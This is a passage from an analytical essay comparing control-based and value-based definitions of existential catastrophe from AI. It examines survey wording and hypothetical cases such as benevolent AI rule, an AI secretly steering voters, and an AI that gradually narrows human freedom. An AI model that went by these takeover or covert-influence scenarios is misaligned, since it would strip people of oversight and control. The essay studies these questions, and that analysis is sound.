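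The comparison is with what the future could have been, not with what people had reason to expect, so it is closer to the best-policy reading of potential than to Greaves's definition. Our researcher should leave benevolent AI rule out if it is close to the best possible future, but she may have to include it if it only amounts to comfortable lives on Earth.

She would also have to consider the cause. Suppose an AI does exactly what people want, but people want far too little and the future loses most of its possible value. More technical research wouldn't have helped, because the AI worked as intended. Bensinger's first question therefore excludes this future, even though a value-based definition might count it as an existential catastrophe.

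Respondents' written comments are the best evidence of how they understood the question. One person who gave 50 per cent on Bensinger's second question, also about drastic loss of value, included in that figure some futures in which people get what they want. In these futures, human preferences are so incoherent that an AI can only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. People who had reflected slightly differently would dislike the result. The respondent admitted that this wasn't quite a central example, but it closely resembles what Ord calls a desired dystopia. Another respondent said that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could move their answers by tens of percentage points. Bensinger warns that the averages leave out many caveats of this kind.

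One commenter on the survey results noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates on somewhat similar questions. In one of them, attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks had estimated only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The commenter considered whether outcomes that lose value without causing extinction could explain the difference, and thought they probably couldn't. That may be right, but it is a guess about what the attendees had in mind, and asking one group both questions would have settled it.

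*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked about lost potential. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues surveyed 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom responded, to learn which routes to catastrophe they considered most likely. The main result was that the respondents disagreed considerably, and most were also very uncertain about their own estimates.

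Some of that disagreement could have been about what "potential" means rather than about AI. Two researchers who assigned the same probability to every possible future could still disagree about how many of those futures were catastrophes, if one measured potential by expected value and the other by what humans can bring about themselves. Respondents who worry about a gradual loss of influence especially need to know which kind of potential the question refers to.

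Two grant-makers, the Future Fund in 2022 and Open Philanthropy in 2023, set prize competition questions about humanity losing its potential as a result of losing control over AI. These questions are stricter than the AI Impacts wording, in which extinction *or* disempowerment is enough, because a future must involve both lost control and lost potential. The questions therefore exclude futures that people ruin while still in charge, and AI rule that preserves humanity's potential. Our researcher should answer 10 per cent if she measures potential by expected value. If she thinks humanity keeps its potential only when humans can choose the future themselves, benevolent AI rule meets both conditions and her answer rises to 30 per cent.

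### Asking about control

Questions about control alone are much easier for our researcher. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent and an average of 34 per cent for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The wording does not require the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. If "disempowerment" means losing power over civilisation, she should answer 30 per cent, however well she expects people to live.

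The median of 25 per cent is two and a half times the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent, but nobody can say how much of the difference comes from dropping "similarly" and "severe". The summit respondents were leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, and they answered more than a year after the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, so they might have given higher numbers to any question about AI risk. To measure the effect of the wording, someone would have to give each version to a random half of the same group.

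Pollsters have asked the public about loss of control and destruction separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults by YouGov for Yahoo News. In that poll, 63 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. So at least 10 per cent thought loss of control likely without thinking destruction likely.

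Those people weren't necessarily expecting benevolent AI rule. They might have imagined a temporary loss of control, or a miserable future in which humanity survived. But the poll does show that ordinary respondents can distinguish the two ideas when asked about each one. An expert survey could also ask about each one, and ask for probabilities.

A question can also be about control over one's own life. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from experts and from forecasters with unusually good records, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the April and May 2026 round, FRI asked how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form meaningful relationships and think creatively, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In Bales's terms, this question is more about incapacitation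 than disenfranchisement. Someone who expected a benevolent AI ruler could predict that all these abilities would improve while humanity lost its say over civilisation.

The next round included a question about political power, but it concerned human governments. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The researcher who expects benevolent AI rule can't express her view through this question either, because a country could turn authoritarian without any AI holding power, and the forecast period may end long before an AI takes over.

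### Counting deaths

For its main question about catastrophe in that May and June 2026 round, FRI asked forecasters for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. The question did not concern control. Forecasters considered one scenario in which AI remained merely a capable assistant and another in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

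| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Benevolent AI rule doesn't meet the question's death threshold, since nobody has to die for it to happen, and neither does a cruel AI regime that keeps nearly everyone alive. The question also covers disasters that are not existential under either kind of definition. A cyberattack that caused a famine and killed a billion people would meet the threshold, but the survivors could keep control and eventually rebuild. The question therefore measures something different from existential risk, rather than a narrower version of it.

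Defining a catastrophe by its death toll makes forecasts easier to check. In 2050, forecasters could agree fairly easily on whether more than a tenth of humanity had died in the preceding five years, but they might still disagree about whether people had lost meaningful influence or most of the future's expected value. A death count is therefore useful for checking predictions against events, but not for finding out how experts regard AI rule.

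An earlier FRI tournament asked about extinction, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a figure of about 3 per cent for extinction from AI this century. Our researcher should answer exactly 4 per cent. As with the death count, she doesn't have to work out what "control", "value", "potential" or "severe" means.

IDM's main subject is a more recent study from MIT, in which 272 experts used a broader definition of catastrophe. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, cost over $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought 18 of 24 types of risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such harm by 2030. Because the definition includes damage to democracy, it can cover a loss of control. Benevolent AI rule could qualify even if it saved lives and made everyone rich, because people could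 no longer choose or remove whoever governed them.

### Which numbers can be compared?

The safest comparison is between answers to the same AI Impacts question in different years, because the questions have stayed almost identical. However, AI Impacts recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in the later surveys. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer to the general question doubled, while the average rose by only about 2 percentage points. Concern therefore probably did rise, but by less than one would conclude from the median alone.

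Even within this series, comparing results across the three versions of the question can mislead. Portfolio gives an average of 18.2 per cent for all 1,489 answers in the 2024 survey, across every version. The comparable average for 2023, weighted by the number of respondents to each version, is about 16.6 per cent. Someone who compared 18.2 with the 19.4 per cent from the 2023 question on inability to control AI would wrongly conclude that concern had fallen.

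Similar questions can get very different answers from different groups. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5 per cent before the event, compared with the researchers' 16.2 per cent. The paper mentions several possible reasons for the difference: people had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have encouraged people to imagine that nobody would try to prevent the disaster.

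In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate matches that of the human experts in the latest survey, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk cautions that these are not independent judgements, because the models probably repeat their training data, including published polls. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right, or that the models and the experts interpret "disempowerment" in the same way.

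Two surveys can also report the same number for very different questions. The median answer is 10 per cent both in the AI Impacts survey and in FRI's rapid-progress scenario. FRI's experts estimated the chance of mass death by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts did not assume rapid progress, had no deadline in the general question and could count outcomes in which people survive without power. Someone who came to think benevolent AI rule more likely might raise their answer to AI Impacts by 20 percentage points and leave their answer to FRI unchanged.

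A probability also isn't comparable to the share of people who are worried. The 63 per cent in the YouGov poll is a share of Americans, and those who said "likely" may have had quite different probabilities in mind. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can take a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something else.

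How a survey asks for an estimate can affect the answer even more than the definition does. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing examples of the odds of unlikely events. Counting benevolent AI rule, rather than excluding it, only triples our researcher's answer, so this effect would be easy to miss when comparing surveys that differ in format.

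The table shows how she should answer the main questions if she thinks benevolent AI rule is close to the best possible future and measures potential by expected value. All the outcomes happen this century, and she expects no catastrophe from anything except AI.

| Question | Type | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 | Control | 30% |
| AI Impacts, general question | Mixed | 10% or 30% |
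| Prize competitions | Mixed | 10% |
| Bensinger, first question | Value | 10% at most |
| FRI, more than 10% of people die | Survival | At least 4% |
| FRI tournament, extinction | Survival | 4% |

Her answer to Bensinger is below 10 per cent if some of the bad outcomes would have happened even with better technical research. Her answer to FRI's death-count question is above 4 per cent if the bad kind of AI rule also begins with a massacre.

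### Two questions instead of one

Someone designing a new survey could separate control from value by asking each respondent both of these questions:

1. What is the probability that, by 2100, AI systems will hold power over the course of civilisation that humans cannot take back? Include futures in which AI has killed everyone. Include futures in which people are flourishing.
2. What is the probability that, by 2100, AI will have permanently made the future less than half as good as you would expect it to be today? Count human extinction as zero. Include such losses whether humans or AI systems hold power.

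Our researcher should answer 30 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second. Someone who agreed with all her forecasts but thought a future without self-government was nearly worthless would answer 30 per cent to both. Respondents should make that judgement themselves, and asking both questions shows it in the results. The one-half figure follows Greaves's more lenient threshold, and survey designers who preferred her stricter one could use one-tenth instead.

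The two totals still don't show how far the outcomes overlap, as the earlier four-outcome example illustrated. Asking experts a short follow-up question would fix this: how likely would the loss of value be if AI systems gained permanent power? This question resembles the last step in Carlsmith's argument, but it doesn't assume that the AI systems have already sought power in harmful ways.

For example, suppose someone answers 30 per cent to the first question, 15 per cent to the second and one-third to the follow-up. Those answers imply a 10 per cent chance of losing both control and most of the future's value, a 20 per cent chance of losing control without losing most of that value, and a 5 per cent chance that AI destroys most of that value while humans are still in charge. A single question about existential catastrophe could not have provided any of these three numbers.

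The 20 per cent could include outcomes other than benevolent AI rule, such as a mediocre AI ruler who made the future somewhat worse than expected but still at least half as good. To isolate the probability of benevolent rule, surveyors would need to describe that case and ask about it directly.

AI Impacts could keep its existing question, which is valuable because its wording has stayed the same, and add a follow-up asking whether respondents had included in their estimates futures in which AI holds power permanently and people live well. Even yes-or-no answers would show whether the latest median of 10 per cent comes mostly from people who count such futures as catastrophes.

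## How do the definitions handle hard cases?

Benevolent AI rule combines four features that could occur separately: an AI holds final power, people have lost theirs, nobody can take that power back, and life is good. The eight cases below each change one or more of these features to show which ones each definition depends on.

1. The fallen dictator. A cruel man rules the world, and his technology would have kept him and his chosen heirs in power for ever. A benign AI overthrows him and governs in his place, and no human can overrule it.
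2. The free dystopia. Humans share power equally and no machine can overrule them. They keep trillions of conscious digital workers in misery. A vote could end this on any day, but most people see nothing wrong with it and the vote never passes.
3. The guardian. An AI that nobody can switch off prevents nuclear war, engineered plagues and the building of a rival AI. It leaves everything else to people.
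4. The dismissible ruler. An AI governs well, and people could remove it by an ordinary vote that it would have to obey. They never do.
5. The happy Earth. An AI with final power keeps a billion people contented on Earth and makes no use of the rest of the reachable universe.
6. The AI citizens. Humans grant AI systems equal rights. The AIs multiply until they lawfully hold nearly all the votes, wealth and public offices, while humans thrive.
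7. The successors. Humanity dies out, and intelligent, conscious beings of another kind take its place and flourish across the galaxy.
8. The hidden hand. Elected governments run the world, but an AI that nobody knows about steers them towards good ends by choosing what voters and ministers read.

The table applies five tests to the event that brings about each situation. An event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently has the effect listed:

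- Best future: the best future that anyone could still bring about becomes much worse.
- Expected value: the future loses more than half of its expected value.
- Human influence: humans lose nearly all their influence over civilisation's course.
- Unintended disempowerment: nearly all humans lose power, and no human intended this.
- Domination: humans become subject to a power that doesn't have to answer to them, and they weren't before.

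Nobody has proposed the last two as definitions in quite this form. We turned Carlsmith's final premise and Sparrow's objection to friendly AI into tests so that we could compare them with the other definitions.

| Case | Best future | Expected value | Human influence | Unintended disempowerment | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AI rule | No | No | Yes | If uninvited | Yes |
| Fallen dictator | No | No | Yes | No | No |
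| Free dystopia | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guardian | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dismissible ruler | No | No | No | No | No |
| Happy Earth | No | Yes | Yes | If uninvited | Yes |
| AI citizens | No | Depends on their goals | Yes | Unclear | Depends on safeguards |
| Successors | No | No | Yes | If unchosen | No |
| Hidden hand | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

Under the best-future test, none of these cases is a catastrophe, because in each one somebody could still bring about a splendid future. The free dystopians could vote to free their workers, and the AI on the happy Earth could start settling other planets. The test has the same weakness here as in Greaves's dictatorship with an escape hatch. If we count only futures that humans could bring about, the answers match those in the human-influence column. For example, the dictator could have chosen to become kind, but after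 his fall no human can choose anything for civilisation.

### Who had power before

Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of a society to an AI from a democracy losing it, but his term "disenfranchisement" covers both. He uses it for when no human process shapes civilisation, and he counts "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as such a process. By that standard, humanity has influence under the dictator and loses it when the AI overthrows him, even though nearly everyone ends up better off and no less powerful than before.

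A control-based definition can avoid this by requiring that many people share the influence. On that definition, the catastrophe happened when the dictator took over, and the AI only replaces one ruler with another. The tests for unintended disempowerment and domination give a similar answer, because billions of people had no power to lose and the dictator is the only person the AI newly dominates.

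The AI is clearly an improvement by the expected-value test. If life under the dictator was worth 1 point on the earlier scale, even an AI that provided only a happy Earth, worth 5, would make the future five times as valuable. But the formula gives absurd results if the dictatorship was so cruel that painless extinction would have been better. Suppose the future was worth −10 and extinction is worth 0. What humanity "has to lose" is then −10, half of which is −5. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is more than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. An AI that improves the future from −10 to −6 also counts, because it causes a loss of −4.

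This doesn't refute Greaves, who assumes in setting up the formula that premature extinction would be enormously bad. That assumption is false under the worst dictatorships. We would fix the problem for this case by requiring that the event make the future worse, but we would still need another benchmark for how large the loss has to be.

### Who counts as humanity

Only the expected-value test counts the free dystopia as a catastrophe, because humans keep all their power and use it to do something terrible. A defender of control-based definitions could reply that the conscious digital workers are part of humanity in the broad sense that Ord favours. Most of humanity would then be powerless, and a test for domination would count this case too. But this reply depends on the victims being people in some sense. If the free humans instead wasted the universe, for instance by agreeing never to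 leave Earth, nobody would be dominated, but the expected-value test might still count this as a catastrophe.

The case of the AI citizens raises the same problem from the other side. In this case, which comes from a comment on Carlsmith's work, the AIs are conscious and extremely competent but mostly have alien goals. Most humans regard them as people. Many humans upload their minds onto computers, and some of them stop calling themselves human.

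Suppose there are eight billion humans and eight trillion AI citizens, each with one vote, so humans together have only 0.1 per cent of the votes. The human-influence test counts this as a catastrophe if it is permanent. The result of the expected-value test depends on what the AIs do with their majority. If their alien goals lead to a future worth 80 points, humanity's prospects have more than doubled from the original 38, but if they lead to a future worth 5, most of those prospects are gone.

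In reply to the comment, Carlsmith defines an AI takeover as any scenario in which AIs that aren't directly descended from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. Uploaded people are descended from human minds, so there would be no takeover if they held 60 per cent of the votes, even though humans with biological bodies might have as little influence as before. A control-based definition must specify whether uploads count as human, because that could determine whether a catastrophe has happened.

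He calls a takeover bad if the AIs seriously violate the norms of human cooperation, for example by breaking the law or using violence, or if the future turns out to have very little value. Benevolent AI rule is therefore a bad takeover if the AI seized power by force, however well people live, but not if people voted for it. The AI citizens broke no laws, so their takeover is bad only if their goals lead to a nearly worthless future.

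Carlsmith adds that the comment makes him more inclined to reserve the term "bad takeover" for uncooperative takeovers. A lawful takeover would then never count as bad, even if the AI citizens filled the galaxy with something worthless. That definition may be useful for judging how AIs behave, but it is a poor measure of how well the future goes. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith also says he prefers the phrase "loss of control" to "AI takeover", because "takeover" suggests a single, coordinated effort. The AI citizens gain control without one, by becoming more numerous, richer and better at winning elections.

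Whether the AIs dominate humans depends on what protects the minority. If independent courts can enforce human rights against the AI majority, humans are in much the same position as any small group in a decent democracy, but they would be at the AIs' mercy if AI voters could repeal those rights whenever they liked. It is also unclear whether anyone intended humans to lose power, because people deliberately granted the AIs rights but perhaps nobody meant to hand over civilisation.

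In the successor case, no humans are left. Greaves thinks the early extinction of humanity would matter so much because humans have two traits. Our sentience gives us a greater capacity for wellbeing than most other animals, and our intelligence gives us the only realistic chance of settling other planets. If a species with both traits replaced us, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The successors could be genetically enhanced people, AI systems or a rival species that evolved through mutation.

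Greaves's formula leaves out value that doesn't depend on our survival, which can include the happiness of AI successors. If AI systems would have flourished across the galaxy alongside living humans, their happiness is not a benefit of our extinction, so it shouldn't offset the loss of whatever value we would have added.

Many people would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe, however happy its successors were. They may care about humans in particular, as parents care about their own children without thinking them more valuable than other people's. An impartial expected-value test leaves out this attachment, but someone who thinks it matters could include it in their account of value.

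Control-based tests have trouble with extinction for a different reason. Dead people usually can't influence anything, but Bales points out that humans might leave a plan for AI systems to carry out after we are gone. Humanity would then in a sense still be directing civilisation, as a person can direct what happens to their money by leaving a will, so extinction might not count as losing control. The domination test handles extinction even worse. Nobody can dominate people who don't exist, so the test alone doesn't count a war that kills everyone as an existential catastrophe. A definition based on domination would have to add extinction separately.

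### Powers that nobody uses

The guardian interferes in people's lives much less than the dismissible ruler, because it only prevents disasters while the ruler decides everything. Yet under the domination test, the guardian is a catastrophe and the ruler is not, because people can remove only the ruler. Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, whose players consent to the coach's authority, fits the dismissible ruler much better than it fits the base case.

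The guardian is clearly an improvement by the expected-value test. Humanity has a 30 per cent chance of extinction at the original starting point. If the guardian removes that risk and changes nothing else, expected value rises from 38 to about 54. People lose the power to start a nuclear war or build a rival AI, but keep nearly all their influence over how civilisation develops.

A guardian might not remain one. The LessWrong post *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that an AI would first leave people free to decide matters it cared less about, then gradually narrow that freedom. For years, such an AI would look like the guardian. The domination test has the advantage of treating the two AIs alike from the start, since both could take more power. The expected-value test can also account for the danger, but only if people estimate how likely it is.

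The dismissible ruler passes all five tests, although daily life might be exactly the same as in the base case. The only difference is a vote that never succeeds. Someone who cares only about value would treat that vote as insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong. The future is worth 80 if the AI stays good and 0 if it goes wrong, unless people notice in time and dismiss it. They have an even chance of doing so, which would return them to their original prospects, worth 38. The vote then raises the expected value of the future from 76 to 76.95.

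The power to dismiss the AI adds less than one point in this example, but under the human-influence test it determines whether the outcome is a catastrophe. If the AI had a 50 per cent chance of going wrong, the same power would add a substantial 9.5 points to a future otherwise worth 40. So the two kinds of definition differ most over a right of dismissal when the ruler is trustworthy and people are least likely to need that right.

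In the hidden hand case, humans make all the decisions but an AI shapes what they believe. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement. Suppose the AI wants to end factory farming and shows voters footage of it until 60 per cent support a ban. The new law follows the voters' wishes, so they seem to have influence. But if the AI had wanted to keep factory farms, it would have shown them something else, and the law would have been different.

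People still have influence if that means making the final decision, but they may have almost none if it means that civilisation would have gone differently had they independently wanted something different. Human campaigners also try to change what voters want, but they do it more or less openly and have rivals who can answer them. Nobody can answer the hidden hand, so it dominates people under either meaning of influence. If journalists later exposed it, people would learn that they had already lost control, as in Greaves's case of secret lock-in.

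### Errors in both directions

The human-influence and expected-value tests both count the happy Earth as a catastrophe, the first because people have lost power and the second because most of the universe is wasted. If people could dismiss the AI, the case would therefore still be a catastrophe under the expected-value test, but not under the human-influence test. The reverse would be true if the AI filled the galaxies with flourishing people. A survey could therefore find that nearly everyone considered the happy Earth a catastrophe without showing which of the two losses they objected to.

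By value-based standards, control-based definitions produce both false positives and false negatives. The human-influence test counts the fallen dictator, the successors and benevolent AI rule as existential catastrophes, although all three may be very good. It also fails to count the free dystopia, which is dreadful. The domination test produces further false positives in the cases of the guardian and the hidden hand.

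Someone who judges by control will say the same about the expected-value test. In their view, it misses benevolent AI rule and the successors, where humans have lost all political power, and wrongly counts the free dystopia as a catastrophe, though people there govern themselves and could put things right whenever they chose. Counting mistakes can't show which side is right, because the two sides disagree about which answers are mistakes.

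Combining the tests doesn't remove the disagreement. If an event is an existential catastrophe when it fails *either* the human-influence or the expected-value test, six of the nine situations in the table count, including the overthrow of a tyrant, or seven if the hidden hand takes away human influence. If an event has to fail *both* tests, only the happy Earth certainly counts, and the AI citizens count if their goals are nearly worthless. This narrower definition excludes the trillions of suffering workers.

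### Tegmark's twelve futures

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes 12 possible futures in which advanced AI is either developed or prevented. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute. Several closely resemble the cases above, and small differences between them change whether the definitions count them as existential catastrophes.

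In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is a good thing. The AI divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life and lets people move between them, so someone might spend a week learning physics in one and then go to a beach resort in another. In every sector, it bans weapons, harming others, evading surveillance and building a rival superintelligence. This is the base case with some details filled in. Tegmark also imagines that some citizens resent having no say in humanity's future and others find their comfortable lives hollow. Only the first complaint is about control, but the second could be a reason to think that the future is worth less than it seems.

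The "protector god" has as much power as the benevolent dictator but hides it. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and many of them doubt that it exists. People who dislike the benevolent dictator because they would *feel* powerless should prefer the protector god, but those who dislike it because they would *be* powerless shouldn't, and the secrecy might also insult them. Hiding also makes the outcome worse by value-based standards, because the AI has to hold back many improvements that would reveal it. If these include curing most diseases, the loss could be very large.

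The "gatekeeper" resembles the guardian, since it interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another superintelligence. But in Tegmark's scenario this holds back technological progress forever. If most of the future's value depends on advanced technology, the gatekeeper could be an existential catastrophe by the expected-value test despite interfering so little in people's lives. The guardian avoids this result only because its ban is assumed to lose so little value.

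Two of the scenarios show why a definition should consider more than whether humans are in charge. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce enormous wealth, which may do good or harm depending on who controls it. In "1984", a human surveillance state permanently prevents superintelligence by banning some kinds of AI research. Humans run both worlds, so neither is an existential catastrophe if any human influence is enough to rule one out. But ordinary people might have no more power than they would under a benevolent AI, and much worse lives.

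In "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI in "benevolent dictator" also has complete power, so a test based only on human influence classifies both scenarios the same way. Most people would surely think the difference matters a great deal, which shows that the amount of power lost is a poor measure of how bad a future is. Both scenarios could still count as catastrophes, because one catastrophe can be much worse than another.

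The remaining scenarios are easier to place. "Descendants" is the successor case with a graceful exit, in which humans are proud of the AIs that replace them, as parents are of a gifted child. "Conquerors" is the version in which the AIs get rid of us. In "libertarian utopia", humans and superintelligent machines live side by side under secure property rights, as they might at the beginning of the AI-citizens case. "Egalitarian utopia" has no property and a guaranteed income. In "reversion", people give up advanced technology and live like the Amish, which might be pleasant but could waste nearly all of the future. In "self-destruction", humans drive themselves extinct before anyone builds superintelligence.

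The Future of Life Institute also asked the public about these futures in an online survey that accompanied the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 respondents, who said which of the 12 scenarios they preferred, who should be in control if superintelligence arrived, and what a future civilisation should strive for. They chose to take part, so we can't infer from their answers what people in general think, even with a sample this large.

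Their preferences would not settle the definition anyway. Someone might choose "benevolent dictator" as the best of the 12 futures and still consider the loss of self-government a catastrophe, if they thought the alternatives were unlikely or worse. Another person might prefer "egalitarian utopia" but consider a benevolent dictator a good second choice. To learn which futures people regard as catastrophes, researchers would have to ask about each one separately. They could also vary one detail at a time, for example by asking half the respondents about a benevolent dictator whom people could vote out.

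### Can we trust our reactions?

Most of these cases assume that the AI is benevolent, which people living through its rise to power could not confirm. A reader who feels uneasy about benevolent AI rule may be reacting to the likely result of trusting such an AI in real life, rather than to the case as described.

A little doubt is enough to produce this reaction. Suppose a reader who cares only about value is told that an AI will deliver a future worth 80. She doesn't quite believe it, and imagines a future worth nothing if the description is wrong. If human control is worth 38, she will prefer it when she thinks the description has more than a 52.5 per cent chance of being false. If human control is worth 70, any chance above 12.5 per cent is enough. Her unease would look like a belief that self-government is valuable in itself, although she doesn't hold that belief.

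Public opinion about real AI is even harder to use as evidence about the imaginary case. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which a majority did not support developing human-level AI until it could be proven safe and controllable. The benevolent ruler is safe but not controllable. People who insist on both conditions might value control for itself or might doubt that anything uncontrollable could be proven safe.

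The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a similar difficulty. In his 1974 thought experiment, people can plug into a machine that gives them any pleasurable experiences they want. Refusing seems to show that they care about more than pleasure, but they might also refuse because they worry that the machine would break down or because they prefer the life they know. People could reject a benevolent AI for the same two reasons.

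To test for a preference for the familiar, we can reverse the case and imagine that humanity has always lived under a kind and competent AI, which now offers to hand power to humans permanently. Someone who would refuse both AI rule today and this offer may mostly dislike large, irreversible changes. Someone who would accept the offer, even knowing that humans would govern somewhat worse, probably thinks self-government is valuable.

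Another way to reduce doubt is to describe the AI's rule as history. Suppose that civilisation has ended after a billion years under an AI that never did anything cruel or stupid. A reader who still thinks something went terribly wrong can't be worried that the AI will turn on people, because it never did. If a reader no longer objects, her original objection was probably about risk. The method is imperfect because readers may still find the history hard to believe.

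Our experience of human rulers also affects our reactions. The economist William Easterly argues that the evidence doesn't support the popular idea that benevolent autocrats speed up economic growth, and that such rulers can claim credit for growth they didn't cause. So people who have learned to distrust claims of benevolence are usually right. Their distrust is good evidence about whether to hand power to an AI, but weak evidence about how to classify one that really is benevolent.

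Doubt affects some cases more than others. If the dictator's rule was worth 1 point and a benevolent AI would deliver 80, someone who cared only about value should welcome the AI even if the chance that it was benevolent was little more than 1 per cent. The free dystopia has no benevolent ruler to doubt, though it does assume that the digital workers are conscious. The successor case depends heavily on a similar assumption. If we secretly doubt that the successors feel anything, we will recoil from a galaxy full of them, even though they are described as flourishing.

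We should also separate whether a future is bad from whether "catastrophe" is the right word for it. Calling the happy Earth a catastrophe sounds strange because nobody there is suffering, but a person could accept that nearly everything of value had gone to waste and still dislike the word. Greaves gives reactions to the word some weight, but not much. She thinks calling the discovery of a secret lock-in a catastrophe would do no practical harm, but she still prefers a definition that avoids it.

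## Does the disagreement count against either kind of definition?

Hard cases can't settle the dispute, because each side thinks the other judges them wrongly. Looking at what happens when people act on a definition helps more, and it raises a serious objection to each kind.

### Treating a welcome world like extinction

A control-based definition puts a world that most people might welcome in the same category as human extinction. Suppose a charity can fund only one of two projects. The first lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The second lowers the chance of benevolent AI rule by two points and raises the chance that humans stay in charge by the same amount. If both outcomes are existential catastrophes, the second project reduces existential risk twice as much as the first.

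On the scale used earlier, benevolent AI rule might be worth 80, while a future in which humans survive and stay in charge is worth about 54 on average. The first project then adds about half a point to the expected value of the future, and the second subtracts about as much. A charity that chose projects by how much existential risk they prevented would be paying to lower the expected value of the future.

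A defender can reply that a definition only sorts events and doesn't rank them. "Crime" covers both shoplifting and murder, and nobody concludes that they deserve the same sentence. This reply is fair, but it isn't available to anyone who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule, which divides all futures into those that are OK and those that aren't. In the forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) complains that people now treat maxipok almost as a principle, though Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb and nobody has rigorously defended it as anything more. Anyone who adopts a control-based definition has an extra reason to give up the rule.

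Value-based definitions are open to nearly the same charge. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at institutes that study existential risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a long critique of their field. They point out that Bostrom's definition covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. They expect many people to find it odd to treat these as equivalent.

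Arepo makes a similar point about a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. If everyone came to believe that creating extra happy people had no value, and so never left Earth, that change of mind would count as an existential catastrophe, although nobody alive would notice anything wrong. Arepo makes this objection despite strongly favouring the moral view behind the definition, on which those extra people do matter.

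Both kinds of definition can therefore put a contented world in the same category as extinction, and they differ only over which contented worlds belong there. This is a reason to be careful with any single term that covers so much, but it gives little reason to prefer one kind of definition to the other.

### Letting the winner declare success

The objection to value-based definitions concerns who applies them. Suppose a company announces that its AI has taken control of the world's governments and armies, and that humanity's prospects have doubled as a result. If the prospects really have doubled, then by a value-based definition no existential catastrophe has happened, and anyone who tries to reverse the takeover might cause one. But nobody outside the company can check whether they have doubled before it is too late to resist.

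The problem is more serious under Greaves's definition, which uses the probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports. Greaves accepts that whether an event is an existential catastrophe is therefore relative to the evaluator. In the earlier example, the public's evidence gave the AI only a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, so its takeover cut expected value from 38 to 8. But the AI knows its own aims well. If its evidence gives a 99 per cent chance that it is benevolent, the same takeover raises expected value to about 79. The AI could then call its takeover an existential eucatastrophe while the public called it an existential catastrophe, and both would be using the definition correctly.

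Greaves mentions that one could use the evidence available to "humanity as a whole", which would match the public's judgment as long as the AI's private knowledge didn't count. With that addition, a value-based definition counts any AI takeover as an existential catastrophe if the public has no strong reason to believe the AI's aims are good, and a company simply asking for trust does not provide one.

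A defender can add that false claims don't discredit the concept they misuse. When a company publishes false accounts, we send in auditors and keep using the concept of profit. But an auditor's report matters because courts and shareholders can act on it, and under benevolent AI rule nobody could act on a bad report. A control-based definition at least depends on something outsiders can often establish, such as whether a parliament could still switch the system off.

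Ambitious people could misuse control-based definitions too. A government might claim that it had to seize every large computer and watch every programmer to keep humanity from losing control to AI. Bostrom has argued that some technologies might make extremely intrusive surveillance and policing necessary to prevent disaster. Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. A control-based definition gives no protection against this unless it also counts permanent rule by a few humans as a loss of control.

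### Priorities and forecasts

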